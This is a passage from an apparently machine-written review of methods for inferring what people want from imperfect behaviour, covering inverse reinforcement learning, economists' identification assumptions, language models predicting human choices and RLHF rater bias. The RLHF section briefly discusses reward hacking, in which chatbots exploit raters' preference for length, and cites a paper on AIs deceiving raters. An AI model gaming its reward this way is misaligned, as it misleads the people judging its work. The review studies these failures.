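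Kim and colleagues' method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One learns a reward function that helps distinguish people's actions from those of a simulated player. The other controls the simulated player and learns to earn more of that reward, which makes its actions more like a person's. In the standard version, the player adds up rewards over an unlimited future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several players that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, then add a learned estimate of all later rewards. Another network gives each player a weight in each situation. If people act like the most short-sighted player whenever a car is close, that player gets more weight in those situations.

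The method can separate what people want from how far ahead they plan only because it assumes that the reward function is the same at every planning depth. If a pedestrian cares more about safety when a car is close, the method may treat part of this as a change in how far ahead they are planning.

Kim and colleagues used data from two games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a simulated road, gaining points for progress and speed and losing them for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored more the faster they drove. The table shows how often people took the action each method predicted as most likely, on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training.

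| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between attempts | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing game, most of the improvement over standard IRL came simply from limiting foresight. In the highway game, letting the depth of foresight vary mattered more. Copying people's actions without inferring what they wanted still gave the best predictions in both games.

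The new method predicted behaviour better than standard IRL, but the two reached similar conclusions about what people wanted. Their inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Standard IRL may have found roughly the right rewards despite its unrealistic planner, or both methods may share the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured success by prediction and imitation, which cannot show which explanation is correct.

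Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire responses. In the crossing game, more anxious people's inferred depths varied less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for game scores. Their tests on simulated behaviour also showed that such a link could arise just because people differ in their typical depth, even if anxious people adjust to the situation as much as anyone else.

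The second comparison was with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. When a vehicle was near, people's inferred depth tended to fall in the crossing game and rise on the highway. More impulsive people showed larger changes in both, with correlations of −0.25 and +0.42 after controlling for scores, but only the highway result was statistically significant. People's rankings on the highway measure also often changed when the researchers repeated the training. These results are weak evidence that the method measures foresight. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred depth changes.

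### Tests that reveal a person's limits

Another way to separate wants from limits is to give people a goal and assume that they pursue it. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with a screening test for cognitive impairment, in which older adults describe how they would walk through a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. The paper uses the same reward function for all 400 participants and estimates each person's rationality parameter from the route, along with four measures of effort, such as how long the person talked while describing each part of it.

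To check the estimates, they simulated shoppers with known parameters. Changing one parameter changed the matching estimate and had almost no effect on the others. This shows the method can recover limits when its assumptions hold. The method cannot distinguish confusion from curiosity in a real participant who wandered past the bakery, because it assumes everyone wants only to finish the shopping.

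The choice of test matters too, because people with different limits may behave identically on an easy one. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, looked for the tests that reveal the most about these limits. They used a game with numbers hidden along the branches of a tree. A player loses a point for each number they uncover, then chooses a path and collects the numbers on it. The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead and could remember the last two or five numbers they had uncovered.

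For each tree, the researchers calculated the expected information gain, which is how much, on average, a player's behaviour would reduce uncertainty about their limits. On the smallest tree, with two levels, players with different limits behaved alike, so the best guess about both foresight and memory was right one time in six, the same as chance. On a tree with five levels, the best guess was right 88% of the time.

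These calculations are slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate them. It ranked the trees in the same order as the full calculation, but so did the simple rule of picking the biggest tree. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of trees in the study and expect the network to be more useful where no such rule exists.

They also found that no tree was best for every purpose. Smaller trees often revealed more per click, which would matter if participants got tired. They report that, with the smallest tree, the method identified every player who looked one step ahead and remembered two numbers, and suggest that simple strategies are easy to recognise in small tests. This finding is less convincing, because if the method was right about all of those players but only one player in six overall, it must have guessed that combination for everyone.

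Dubey and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known limits, but only on simulated players whose rewards they knew and whose planning followed their model exactly. A real player might uncover extra numbers out of curiosity, and the method would have to attribute those clicks to the player's planning or memory.

### What uncertain decisions reveal about wants

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) had earlier shown that some situations also reveal more than others about what people want. Its main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c measure how bad it is to treat a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c how bad it is not to treat a patient who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. So a doctor who treats at 10% or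 above considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

An observer who knows each patient's probability of having a heart attack can estimate c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If every patient either clearly is or clearly isn't having a heart attack, all sensible doctors make the same decisions, and the observer can't learn c from any amount of data. Uncertain cases are informative because doctors with different values of c make different decisions about them.

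Laidlaw and Russell proved how many decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

Here p measures how many patients have probabilities close to the threshold c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are close to c, it takes 738 decisions.

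The proof also covers some imperfect doctors. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them. An observer who knows this can work out each patient's probability from those two readings and find the threshold as before. An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor uses may still be able to recover c exactly, but they need to see more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold.

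The observer can separate the doctor's wants from their mistakes here by assuming that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information they consider. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, even unlimited data may not determine c. Shah and colleagues' experiments, which assumed near-optimal behaviour, therefore also relied on the network's starting point and its tendency to find simple planners.

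The proof does not cover doctors who misjudge probabilities, which prospect theory suggests is common. Suppose a doctor acts as if a 1% chance of a heart attack were 6%, and considers a missed heart attack about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This doctor will start treating patients when their actual chance of a heart attack is 1%. An observer who assumes the doctor judges probabilities accurately will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad, and seeing more decisions of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

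In both Laidlaw and Russell's result and Dubey and colleagues' work, situations are more informative when different people would act differently in them. Dubey and colleagues know what the player wants and infer the player's limits, whereas Laidlaw and Russell restrict the doctor's possible limits and infer what the doctor wants.

### What economists fix in advance

Economists who study sequences of choices, a field called dynamic discrete choice, have worked out precisely what an analyst must assume. Rawat and Rust show why assumptions are needed by counting unknowns. Suppose a person can be in ten situations and has two options in each. Their policy consists of ten probabilities, one for each situation. Describing their rewards, their discount factor and their beliefs about where each option leads takes about 200 numbers, so the ten probabilities cannot determine them all.

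Economists usually make up the difference with three assumptions:

- They set the discount factor to a plausible value.
- They assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities.
- They fix the reward of one action in each situation. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues gave a value of zero to stopping.

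If the person is also noisily rational, their behaviour is enough to identify all the other rewards. Economists can instead assume that rewards follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers.

Without the third assumption, some ambiguity about the rewards remains even if the analyst knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. Adding a reward for arriving in a situation and an equivalent penalty for leaving it gives the person no reason to act differently, because the two cancel out over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind. Kim and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by assuming that their reward function included no such adjustment.

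Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose someone enrols on 80% of the training courses they are offered because the courses lead to better jobs. This reward function gives ln 0.8 for enrolling and ln 0.2 for declining, and reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. But it doesn't include the jobs, so it would predict the same enrolment rate even if employers stopped valuing the courses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance has a noisy-rational explanation of this general kind, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the person is noisily rational.

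Economists can also fix the rewards and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. They also limited the form the beliefs could take, and then inferred from the direction of the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances. They concluded that mistaken beliefs explained why the players did not serve in the best way. If some players were instead saving energy for later games, anyone using this method would mistake their wants for false beliefs.

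Observing people in more than one setting can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues proved that watching the same noisily rational person in two settings determines their rewards up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Yao and colleagues showed that observing experts who look different distances ahead can identify both rewards and discount factors. However, Rawat and Rust point out that little work has yet been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they cannot find the best option or because they have false beliefs.

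Economists normally don't know people's true rewards, so they cannot test their methods the way Shah and colleagues did. A good substitute is to test whether a model can predict how people will respond to a change. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin and by Lee and colleagues, in which a model fitted only to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This test is much harder than predicting more of the same behaviour, and the reward function based on logarithms would fail it. A model that treats a bias as a preference could still pass if the bias affects both groups in the same way.

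## Language models as predictors of human choices

A designer could use a large language model, instead of a planner, to predict what a person would do. These models learn by predicting text, much of which describes what people did and why, so they may have learned how people choose, including their common mistakes. If so, a language model could serve as the generative model of behaviour needed to infer what people want.

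### Predictions that follow expected value

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the first half of 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They used the same 9,831 pairs of gambles as Peterson and colleagues. For each pair, they gave each model the payoffs and probabilities and asked it to predict which gamble a participant would choose. In some runs the model answered immediately, and in others it reasoned step by step first.

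The table compares the predictions with the share of people who chose each gamble, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.46 | 0.57 |
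| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

When the five models reasoned before answering, all of them predicted choices that followed expected value more closely than people's real choices did. Reasoning brought GPT-4 Turbo's predictions only slightly closer to what people did, but much closer to what a perfectly risk-neutral person would do. GPT-4 Turbo made different errors when it answered immediately. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly used the true probabilities but sometimes ignored them, as if a 1% chance and a 99% chance were the same.

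The way Liu and colleagues asked the question may have exaggerated the gap. A model that reasoned first gave one answer per problem, whereas the human data were the percentages of people who chose each gamble. If 60% of people take the better gamble, the best single prediction is that a person will take it, but a list of such predictions makes everyone look rational. The researchers also asked for percentages, which avoids this problem. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value then fell from 0.94 to 0.85, still far above the 0.48 for people's choices.

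The prompts also described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which sounds like an instruction to calculate expected values. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

Expected value was also an imperfect standard of rationality because, according to the prompts, participants received 10% of any winnings and paid nothing for losses. A coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 would therefore bring an average bonus of $7.50, while a certain $50 would bring only $5, even though the flip has the lower expected value. Some choices that departed from expected value may have been sensible.

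Even with these reservations, the models would be poor planners for a system that infers wants. A system that expects people to follow expected value will conclude that cautious people do not care about money, which is the same mistake the risk-neutral observer made about the refused coin flips.

### Sharing people's assumptions about one another

Liu and colleagues' other experiment tested inference in the opposite direction. It reused the 47 choices between bags of sweets that students had ranked for Jern and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, so each model compared them two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons.

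When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' ranking and 0.95 with the ranking from the inverse model based on noisy rationality. For choices between electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the inverse models. Where people and the inverse models disagreed, GPT-4o's answers were therefore closer to people's.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the language models, like people, expect others to choose more rationally than they do. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. However, Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so they could not check whether people and language models make the same errors in predicting those choices.

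The test with sweets also omits the hardest part of the problem, because none of its 47 choices involves temptation or an overlooked option. A model could match people's choices perfectly on this test and still be wrong about what the diner who gave in to doughnuts wanted.

Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to meet people's expectations and another to reproduce their behaviour. A system that infers what people want needs the second, but its users may prefer the first. If people also overestimate each other's rationality, they will tend to find a model's mistaken interpretations convincing.

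### Newer models

Several later studies have examined the choices newer language models make themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were consistently more rational than those that do not. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared the reasoning of older and newer models. Both could calculate expected value, but the older models gave more weight to the details of the scenario, while the newer ones more often did the calculation straight away and acted on the result.

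These results do not show what the models would predict about people. An economist may always maximise expected value and still know that most people do not.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of the participants in business experiments. On average, the models' decisions were closer to the best ones than people's were, but not always. In one experiment, participants forecast demand from past sales. When demand was stable, the best forecast ignored the latest fluctuation, but people moved their forecasts 59% of the way towards it. When demand was unstable, they should have moved 94% of the way but moved 89%. The language models reacted less than people in both cases, which made them more rational than people when demand was stable and less rational when it was unstable. Making a language model generally less rational would therefore not be enough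 to make its decisions match people's.

Developers first train a large language model to predict text and then train it further, for instance to be a useful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after this further training, using a large collection of psychology experiments. Before the further training, each new generation matched human behaviour better than the last. The further training made the match worse across model families and sizes, especially in newer models. The text-trained model that a chatbot is built from may therefore be a better guide to how people behave than the chatbot.

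### Simulating particular people

A language model asked to predict what "a person" will do has no information about that person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) supplied much more information. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

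Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The model received information about each participant and had to answer new questions as that person would. The table shows the share of participants' answers it matched on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and its average error in the games on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
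|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own response two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The original version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. The current figures are 87% for simulations based on interviews alone and 92% for those based on interviews and surveys. These ratios overstate the simulations' accuracy, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Simulations based on interviews alone close about half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and those that also use surveys close about two thirds.

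Predictions were much worse for the games. Two-hour interviews did not help Claude predict what people would do with real money, and none of its simulations was clearly better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Its predictions leaned towards whatever would earn the player most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

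They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2% of survey answers. In the games, it reduced the error to 0.24 by predicting the same response for nearly everyone, and it overestimated people's generosity instead of their selfishness.

Park and colleagues call the lean towards higher earnings "hyper-rationality", but whether that label fits depends on what people want. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with another. Keeping all of it is rational for someone who cares only about money, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer to give half away. Claude's error could therefore be a wrong model of how people choose or of what they value, and a system that assumed the first would treat generosity as a mistake to correct.

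### Training on ten million choices

Another approach is to train a language model directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary English for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Each transcript includes the instructions one participant received and everything they saw and chose during a session. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

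Binz and colleagues added adjustable parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict only the participants' responses and called the model Centaur. For the main test, they held back data from a tenth of the participants. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101, including a familiar task with a new story, a choice among three options where the closest training task had two, and a set of logic problems.

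Each model was scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual responses. The table shows the average scores converted back into probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | – |

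Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where researchers compared them. This is strong evidence that one model can predict choices across many laboratory tasks. But part of Centaur's advantage may come from how the comparison was set up, because each specialised model used the same settings for every participant, whereas Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from earlier in the session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit specialised models to each person separately.

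### Does Centaur behave like a person?

Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving as they would. Suppose a participant presses the left button 55 times, notices that the right one now gives better rewards, and presses it 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same model plays the game alone, it presses the same button every time.

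They therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur often adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. For this game, they compared Centaur with choices generated by a standard learning model, not with real people. In another game, real people explored more when they had more turns left to use what they learned, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on this type of game and reported that its scores and exploration resembled people's, so the two groups disagree about how well it does.

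This distinction matters for an assistant that plans ahead. To work out whether a reminder on day seven would help a procrastinating writer, the assistant has to simulate the days that follow, without the writer's real choices to correct its predictions each day.

Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of responses and does not really understand the tasks. They tested it on four of the experiments it predicted best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". It still beat them on two when they removed everything except the participant's choices.

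The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the transcript shows that the participant does not always press J, so a good predictor should learn to ignore the instruction. Centaur also did worse under all three changes, so it was making some use of the missing text.

Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's request for comment on a later critique when it published its article. The most detailed answer to that critique comes from Oh and Gobet (2026). In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, they trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the transcripts. When they kept the layout and the choices but replaced the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. Models trained this way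 therefore depend heavily on the details of the task, at least in the experiments Oh and Gobet examined.

Oh and Gobet also found that some of their models predicted new participants' choices as well as a copy of Centaur did, with less than a hundredth as many parameters. But on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of their fourteen models did better than the best ordinary language model in the study, which had not been trained on human choices. This limit matters more for practical use, because lunch orders and career decisions differ from the laboratory tasks in Psych-101 far more than those 18 experiments do.

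### Prediction without a separate place for wants

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur offers no mechanism that could produce the choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence of thinking as they do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

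Namazova and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for forecasting choices doesn't need a realistic mechanism. Like the unrestricted network for gambles, Centaur has no reward function to adjust, which is a drawback for inferring what people want. A designer could instead try describing a person's wants in the prompt, asking for the probability of each action, and applying Bayes' rule.

The Psych-101 dataset rarely provides evidence of how people with different wants would behave in the same situation, so nobody could be confident in an answer drawn from it. Its participants mostly pursue goals set by an experimenter, and Binz and colleagues say that it neglects information about how individuals differ. A model could predict all of these choices well without learning how different wants change behaviour.

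### Cognitive models written as code

Language models can also help researchers write explicit models of choice, which are easier to inspect. Binz and colleagues tried this with data from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Some experts were more reliable than others. They gave the choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain them. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert.

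Binz and colleagues turned this suggestion into a formula. It explained the choices better than the three rules in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert had liked it. The researchers replaced the formula's strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. This improved the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

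Centaur was useful here because it showed which choices were predictable, and so where the researchers could improve their own formula. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour any theory could predict.

The final formula is a much better explanation than Centaur because a reader can see how each rating affects the choice, but it still does not separate wants from mistakes. Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the two least reliable like only product B. One rule from the original study gives the experts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.3. Someone who just wants the better product but chooses A has probably given too much weight to one opinion. Someone else might choose A because they care most about a quality that only the best expert can judge, and the same formula fits both people's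 choices.

Other researchers have automated more of the modelling. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a system by Rmus and colleagues in which a language model writes cognitive models as working programs. These matched or beat both Centaur and the best handwritten models. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that Castro and colleagues have used language models in a similar way to explain animal behaviour. In its own system, a language model writes a new probabilistic model for each situation, to capture how people reason about situations that no researcher prepared for.

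*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain a person's observed actions. The method favours concise programs and assumes that people follow fixed routines, which is often reasonable for predicting everyday behaviour. But the shortest program for a routine may not mention any goal. Like the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the program "Walk to the canteen at noon and order A" predicts the inattentive customer's usual lunch without implying that the customer likes A, wants B or has any preference.

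*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) gets closer to identifying mistakes. It studies wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver must work out how to transform a grid. The researchers give a language model a program that solves the puzzle correctly and ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces a person's wrong answer. The changed lines are an explicit hypothesis about where that person's reasoning went wrong.

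The method can classify those lines as a mistake only because the researchers know the goal, as with the volunteers steering a robot arm to a block. For the canteen customer's lunch, researchers have no known correct choice to compare against.

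## Chatbots trained on human ratings

Developers train most modern chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference inference. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that would explain the raters' choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model is an estimate of what the raters want, and it depends on an assumption about how they choose.

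### The formula for a rater

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is noisy rationality with only two options. The general rule gives A a probability of exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr(A)) produces the formula above. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to short video clips of a system's behaviour. It compares the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

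The formula implies that raters almost never choose a clip that is much worse than the other. People sometimes make careless errors however large the difference, so the 2017 paper also assumed that 10% of responses were random. Even the best possible clip then wins at most 95% of its comparisons. This adjustment allows for carelessness but not for a bias towards one kind of answer.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that if raters see everything and choose as the formula predicts, unlimited comparisons would determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the formula is an assumption about the planner.

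### When raters favour long answers

Suppose β is 1 and a long answer is truly worse than a short one by 0.5, but raters' bias towards length adds 1.0 to the long answer's appeal. They then choose as if the long answer were better by 0.5, and pick it 62% of the time. Without the bias, they would pick it 38% of the time.

The reward model has no separate term for the raters' bias, so it gives the long answer a score 0.5 higher than the short one. The margin of error on this difference is about 0.4 with 100 ratings and about 0.04 with 10,000, so the extra ratings only make the wrong estimate more precise. Assuming a different β for all the ratings doesn't help either, because it only rescales the difference.

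Training then exaggerates the raters' preference. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.5/c), where c is the penalty's weight. If c is 0.1 and the chatbot originally wrote long answers half the time, it will write them 99% of the time after training, although only 62% of the ratings favoured them.

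*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors made by tired or upset raters can persist even in a large data set if they are systematic, particularly when raters share the same working conditions. The paper's numbers are only illustrative. In the length example, if a fifth of raters had the bias, the reward model would still score the short answer higher, but by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The ranking would reverse if more than half had it.

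Real raters seem to favour length. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they often find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement from RLHF.

The bias still affects newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens (fragments of words) to 2,343 on a test of difficult requests. Training with rewards rescaled to discourage padding left the average almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on the test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore not needed for a good score.

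Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but several of the newer models penalised long answers. Attempts to remove the bias could leave a model preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards other features that raters mistake for quality.

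### Assuming too much or too little reliability

β is meant to measure raters' unreliability, which is a different problem from bias. Suppose one of two answers is better by 1, a system has to infer which, and a rater picks the worse one by mistake. If the system assumes a β of 5, this rating multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by 148. With a β of 1 it multiplies them by 2.7, and with a β of 0.2 by only 1.2. But a low β also makes the system learn slowly from good ratings.

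Ghosal and colleagues measured these effects with simulated people on coloured grids, who gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot partway. To estimate β for each type of feedback, the researchers first gave people a reward function to pursue, so that mistakes were visible. When feedback was very noisy, using the estimated β led to much lower regret than assuming a β of 1, and to about the same regret as knowing the true value. The researchers also proved that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the system assumes. This helps to explain why it is safer to set β too low than too high.

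Estimating β also partly compensated for some systematic biases, such as being short-sighted or noticing only the most intense moments, though a model of the actual bias often did much better. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The best β for these people varied with what they wanted, so an estimate from one task was unreliable for another.

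A system that can choose which type of feedback to request also needs β to make that choice. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people were noisy, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator can take many uninformative routes, whereas a comparison can offer two routes that differ in a useful way. A system that overestimates people's reliability may therefore request the wrong type of feedback as well as misinterpret it.

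Seven people then took part in a study in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Using an estimated β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system chose which feedback to request. This supports estimating β separately for each type of feedback, but navigating a coloured grid is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers. A developer could calibrate raters by telling them to prefer brief answers, but this would measure how well they follow that instruction, which may differ from how reliably they express their own preferences.

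### A different β for each rating

A lower β makes a rating count for less, so a developer could lower it only for the ratings that seem biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge which ratings those are. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

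The judge estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and a formula turns this into a β between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

β falls to one half when D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.5 got 0.05. The judge considers the answer the rater chose as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the mistake about Linda still gets a high β. When Horter and colleagues adjusted β based on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

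The researchers used two collections of multiple-choice questions, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000, designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the ratings, and in the main experiments every question had three ratings for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They then trained a reward model and a chatbot, both based on the small open model Mistral-7B.

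The table shows how often the chatbot correctly answered new questions from the larger collection. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training can exaggerate a bias in the ratings. In the middle row, a quarter of the ratings were correct, but the chatbot trained with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time. Lower fixed values, such as 0.1, did no better. Adjusting β for each rating also improved Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. It didn't significantly change Mistral's score on a separate test of truthfulness. On the smaller collection, the chatbot trained with an adjusted β was right 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. Its improvement over the untrained model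 was not statistically significant because there were only 21 test questions.

The method works by giving some ratings more weight than others. With three biased ratings for each correct one, the reward model will score the correct answer higher if the β for the correct rating is more than three times the β for the biased ones. In the length example, the ratio would have to be more than 1.65. The size of the difference between the scores depends on the judge, so it may not match the true difference of 0.5.

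These results are better evidence that the judge is useful than that the ratings are. Every question had the same three-to-one majority for the wrong answer, so everything that pointed to the right answer came from the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it was at most 1 point higher. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's opinions alone.

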